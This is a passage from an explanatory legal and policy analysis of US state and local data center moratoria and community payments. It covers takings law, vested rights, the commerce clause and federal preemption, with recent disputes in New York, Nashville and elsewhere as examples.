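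Small towns' lack of staff and money is a good argument for state help, such as New Jersey's help desk, or for a state agency that enforces minimum terms. It is a weak argument for preemption, because a town can get legal help and still keep its vote.

Effects beyond the host town are a better reason for the state to intervene. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (2026) points out that data centers affect utilities, watersheds and the surrounding air as well as the host community. When Sioux Falls, South Dakota, rezoned land for a data center near the neighboring city of Brandon, Brandon's residents had no official say, News From The States reported. Representative John Sjaarda proposed requiring data centers and other sites that use at least 20 MW to get a permit from every city or county within a mile that has zoning. SB 135 contains no such rule.

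Giving every neighboring town a veto could stop projects that would benefit all of them. Suppose a data center would produce $5 million a year for a host town and two neighbors to share, while costing each neighbor $500,000. All three towns could gain, but if each held out for $2 million, their demands would total $6 million and the developer would leave. A fixed share of the revenue, like the one Pennsylvania gives towns near gas wells, would compensate the neighbors without letting either block the deal.

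The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) warns that restrictions in one place may push data centers into neighboring communities. The institute wants to stop rapid data center growth, so it recommends state or regional moratoria as well as local bans. A state that wants data centers could use the same evidence to argue for preemption. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of development in 2025, though some of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

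A town that needs revenue, such as Jay, may be hurt more by losing the power to approve a project than by losing the power to refuse one. Monterey Park's voters want no data centers at all. A state could respect both choices by setting a standard payment and letting towns decide the location, as Pennsylvania has done with gas wells since its court's zoning ruling. Developers would still have to find a willing town, which the November results suggest is getting harder.

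## What legal limits do these measures face?

A developer that is blocked by a moratorium, or thinks a required payment is too high, can sue. In 2026 developers across the country filed federal lawsuits claiming that local moratoria denied them due process and targeted their projects, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. The law firm Thompson Hine expected challenges to New York's order too, but nobody had filed one when the firm wrote, and nobody appears to have by early December.

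### Is a temporary pause a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires a government that takes private property for public use to pay for it. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government must almost always compensate the owner when a rule permanently removes all economic use of a property.

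Landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that temporary bans should get the same treatment. A regional agency had stopped virtually all building on their lots for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6 to 3. The majority reasoned that land keeps its value for the years after a ban ends, so a temporary ban doesn't take all of that value. The majority also worried that automatic compensation would push officials to rush their planning.

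Courts instead apply a balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978). They consider how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government took. A rule that singles out one owner is more suspect than one that covers a whole industry.

Most developers would struggle to show a large enough loss for a takings claim. Suppose a developer pays $30 million for a site and can still build there after a one-year pause. At a 5% discount rate, the site is worth about $28.6 million when the pause begins, a loss of less than 5%. For a three-year pause, the loss would be about 14%. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by 75% or more. The developer's lost rent could be much larger, and Kaizen's estimate is about $130 million a year for a 60 MW data center. But takings claims usually depend on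 the value of the property, not the profits of a business that doesn't exist yet.

The length of the pause also matters. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", though it accepted one nearly three times as long. New York's order is vulnerable on length because it lasts until a study is finished. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) says the study is due within 12 months, but Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline.

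A recent case from Nashville suggests that a government can't avoid a lawsuit by putting a project on hold with no end date. The city had put an indefinite hold on a permit for apartments that its zoning allowed by right, because it might later want the land for a road. A trial judge dismissed the developer's takings claim as premature, since the city had never refused the permit. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed, reasoning that an indefinite hold was itself a decision. The court didn't decide whether the hold was a taking, and its rulings don't bind courts in New York.

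If a developer did win a takings claim, the government would have to pay for the period when the taking was in force, even if it lifted the moratorium (*First English*, 1987).

### Can a town demand $1 million per megawatt?

A required payment faces a stricter test than a pause. In *Nollan* (1987), California officials would let a couple replace their beach house only if the public could walk across their beachfront. They said the larger house would block the ocean view from the road. The Supreme Court found no real connection between the blocked view and a path along the beach, and held that a permit condition must address a harm the project causes.

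*Dolan* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand in exchange for a permit. An Oregon city wanted a store owner to give up land for a bike path in return for permission to expand. The city hadn't shown that the extra customers would create enough traffic to justify the path. The Court required "rough proportionality", which means officials must assess the particular project but don't need an exact calculation.

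*Koontz* (2013) extended both rules to demands for money and to cases where officials refuse a permit because the applicant won't pay. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California man challenged a $23,420 traffic fee for putting a manufactured home on his land. State courts had exempted the fee from these rules because it came from a general schedule that elected officials had adopted. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption but left open whether a fee for a whole class of projects needs as much tailoring as one for a single project.

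A flat $1 million per MW would be hard to defend as a condition of a permit. Suppose a town demands $50 million from a 50 MW data center and can document $12 million of costs for roads, water pipes and fire equipment. The town would need to justify the other $38 million. New York's list of suggested uses includes schools and child care, but Reinvent Albany objected that data centers don't create the need for these, and a developer would make a similar argument under *Nollan*. The flat rate is also a problem under *Dolan*, because doubling a data center's power use doesn't necessarily double its wear on roads.

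New York's figure is only advice, which protects the state more than the town. A developer would have trouble challenging a recommendation in court because it takes nothing from anyone. But Davis Polk expects towns to use the framework as a baseline for negotiations. If a town refuses a permit until the developer pays the recommended amount, the developer can sue under *Koontz*, and the town would then need its own evidence of the project's effects.

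New York towns also need authority under state law to charge such a fee. In 1989 the state's highest court struck down a traffic impact fee in Guilderland, near Albany, because state law already governed how towns pay for roads. A town that wants the full $1 million per MW therefore has good reason to collect it another way.

| How the town or state gets the money | Main legal test | Risk for a $50 million payment |
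|---|---|---|
| The town demands it for a permit | *Nollan* and *Dolan* | High, beyond the costs the town can document |
| The developer pays in return for a tax abatement | Contract law and the state's rules on abatements | Lower, since the developer has no right to the abatement |
| The legislature imposes a tax per MW | The state's tax rules | Lower, since the Court has said that taxes aren't takings |
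| The developer volunteers it in a contract | Contract law | Lower, unless the town was really demanding it for a permit |

Offering a tax abatement gives a town legal protection as well as leverage, but the abatement may cost the town more than the payment brings in. A state tax, like Pennsylvania's fee on gas wells, avoids that problem.

Regulators can defend charges for the power grid more easily than a flat community payment if the amounts are based on the costs each customer imposes. Davis Polk reports that Hochul's order also has the state consider a Grid Acceleration Fund, which data centers would pay into up front. They might also pay into an insurance pool, in case a data center closes before it has covered the cost of its equipment.

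An invalid payment can lead to lawsuits long after a town collects it. Axios' *Lawsuit win means sidewalk requirements remain* (2021) describes a Nashville rule that required home builders on or near busy roads to build a sidewalk or pay into a city fund. A federal judge upheld the rule that year, but the Sixth Circuit later found it failed the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests. The city stopped enforcing it in May 2023, according to Midpage, a case-summary site. Builders then sued for damages, and a court let some of their takings claims proceed. A town that had already spent a $50 million payment on a school might find it very hard to return the money.

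### What a governor can do without the legislature

A legislature can pause a state permit by changing the law that created it, but a governor has to work within existing law. In 1978 New York's highest court struck down an order by Governor Hugh Carey that required many state employees to disclose their finances, because he was setting policy that legislators hadn't enacted. In 1985 the court allowed Governor Mario Cuomo to have state agencies help people register to vote, because election law already favored wider registration.

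Hochul can argue that her order is like Cuomo's. The Department of Environmental Conservation already has to consider a project's environmental effects, and state law already provides for studies of a whole class of projects. A developer could reply that state law also sets deadlines for the department to process permits, and that a governor can't waive them by order. New York governors can suspend laws during a declared disaster, but it is doubtful that a surge in data center proposals qualifies as one.

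Davis Wright Tremaine raises the related question of whether the order amounts to a new regulation. State agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments before it takes effect. Hochul's order applies a general rule to every data center of at least 50 MW and took effect the day she signed it.

The legislature's act would largely solve this problem. It would add a new article to the Environmental Conservation Law and amend several other statutes, according to Best Law Firms. Hochul therefore has a legal reason to sign some version of it, even if she wants a narrower pause. The takings questions would remain, because a statute must meet the same constitutional test as an order.

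The first court ruling may come in Oregon, where Umatilla is challenging Governor Kotek's pause on pollution permits. Her lawyers will probably have to explain how the pause differs from the statewide moratorium she had said she couldn't impose alone.

Local governments have also lost in court over their authority to impose moratoria. In September 2026, a California court struck down Imperial County's moratorium because the county hadn't shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, as state law requires for an emergency moratorium (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The county began drafting a replacement, and the disputed data center still needed an environmental review.

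In Logan County, Illinois, a moratorium failed without a lawsuit. The county board approved a 12-month pause in May, but the local state's attorney declared it invalid. That put a $5 billion Hut 8 data center back on track for a possible vote as early as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

### Projects already under way

A developer with a **vested right** can finish a project under the old rules. States differ on when that right begins. In Washington State, a complete building permit application is generally enough. In New York, a developer usually needs a valid permit and must have done substantial work and spent substantial money in reliance on it.

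Hochul's order is more generous to developers than New York's ordinary vested-rights rule because it exempts any application that the state had already declared complete. A developer whose application was still incomplete on July 14 probably has no vested right, even if it had spent millions on land and engineering. It might still argue that the state treated it unfairly if a similar project was exempt because officials had processed that project's paperwork faster.

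Kosek and Lee point out that nothing in the order halts renewals of permits for projects under construction. They still advise companies to check this with the state, since officials could read the order more broadly.

A contract with a town or county offers a developer limited protection from a state moratorium. Frederick County promised not to change its zoning while a developer builds, but a county normally can't limit the state's power to change the law, so a developer needs that protection from the state.

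The best current test of vested rights is in Nashville, where the company DC Blox wants to build a data center next to the zoo. More than 500,000 people signed a petition against the project, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). Nashville Scene reports that on July 21 the city's council unanimously paused all data center permits until December 1 and, at the same meeting, passed strict permanent rules. DC Blox sued in federal court on August 11. It called the moratorium a "targeted attack" and argued that it had a vested right because the zoning allowed a data center when it applied for permits.

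In October, a federal judge dismissed at least part of DC Blox's suit, finding that the company had been inconsistent about what property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company could refile. Accounts differ on how much of the suit survived. Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*, writes that the court "largely dismissed" the case, while Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reports that the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to refile them. The judge also refused to block the moratorium while the case continued.

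The moratorium then expired on schedule, but the more important question of which rules apply to the project remained. The city's zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, sided with DC Blox. "You can't change the rules midstream," he told the Board of Zoning Appeals on December 3, according to Focal News' *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026), an unsigned local report. The zoo replied that a right vests only when the city issues a building permit, which DC Blox didn't have. The board agreed with the zoo, though its chair called the state law "weirdly written". The company can appeal, and Focal News reported that a federal hearing was also due that week.

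This case suggests that a short pause can succeed even if a court might eventually have found a legal flaw in it. Nashville's lasted just over four months, and many lawsuits take longer than that to decide. A developer may care much more about the permanent rules that follow.

Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in federal court in August, claiming that its moratorium unlawfully stopped their application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). They want to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel mill site (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). In Georgia, a company is suing DeKalb County for $30 million, claiming that officials misled it for several years into believing it could build a data center on its land (WSB-TV, 2026, *$30M lawsuit claims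 DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*).

A lawsuit can change policy without succeeding. Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium within weeks of a claim for more than $100 million. A state has far more lawyers and money than a small county, so developers would be less likely to scare it into settling.

### Can a state turn away an industry that serves other states?

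The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from that power a limit on the states. A state law that discriminates against other states' businesses is almost always invalid. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on bringing most out-of-state waste into New Jersey because the state let its own residents use the same landfills.

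Courts are much more lenient toward a law that treats local and outside companies alike. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they strike it down only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that barred the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states.

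New York's pause should pass this test. A New York company that wants to build a 60 MW data center has to wait just as long as one from California. The pause isn't discriminatory just because most of the companies that build very large data centers may come from elsewhere. In 1978 the Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running gas stations even though every producer the ban affected came from outside the state.

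A commercial developer could still object that Hochul's order shows favoritism by exempting Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutions. However, the order also exempts research and education more broadly, and Empire AI doesn't compete with commercial developers for most of their customers.

Reserving a data center's output for local users would be riskier. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from keeping cheap hydropower for its own residents. CenterState CEO's proposal to set aside some computing power could face the same objection if the state made it mandatory. Strict local hiring rules could also be unconstitutional if they shut out workers from other states. New York avoids most of this risk by recommending local hiring rather than requiring it.

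### What the federal government could do

Congress could bar states from enforcing data center moratoria, since data centers are part of interstate commerce. But under the Supreme Court's federalism rulings, it couldn't order state officials to run a federal permit program. The president can't cancel a valid state law by executive order.

President Trump condemned New York's pause the day after Hochul ordered it and said she opposed data centers for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). In November he was still insisting that companies build data centers in the United States (Goldwasser, 2026, *San Diego cities push back on data centers*). But in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he asked advisers for a bill to override many of those laws but told them not to propose overriding state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from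 general permitting reforms.

Some of Trump's supporters want him to go further. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. One possible tool is the Clean Air Act, which requires a decision on permits for some major new pollution sources within a year of a complete application. Enforcing that deadline is a much narrower power than canceling a moratorium. The one-year period also might never begin in New York, because its order sets aside applications before the state declares them complete. Federal officials could call that an evasion, and New York could point out that the act lets states adopt stricter pollution rules.

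The administration can also intervene in lawsuits. In September it asked to join a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights group, had brought against Elon Musk's AI company over a data center in South Memphis. The government called the site critical to military efforts (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). It could make a similar argument against a state pause, but a military need for one data center wouldn't justify exempting every data center from the pause.

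Members of Congress have found more agreement on electricity costs than on moratoria. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers cover their own power costs, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Regulators could still reject the idea. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld an earlier energy law that worked this way, so the approach is on fairly safe constitutional ground. Sivak and Merino (2026) report in *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* that on September 30 Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican bill meant to shield consumers from data centers' energy costs.

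Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The next day Brett Guthrie, the Republican who will chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee until Democrats take over, was still firmly opposed to a pause, according to Patteson and Merino's *Daily on Energy* (2026).

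A national moratorium is still unlikely while Trump is president. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. The change of control matters more for bills that would override state moratoria, because Democratic leaders can keep them from reaching a vote. They could also try to use spending bills to limit federal lawsuits against states, though Trump would have to sign those bills.

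A bill on electricity costs has a better chance of passing, since both parties support the goal and the election is over. It would probably leave states free to set stricter terms.
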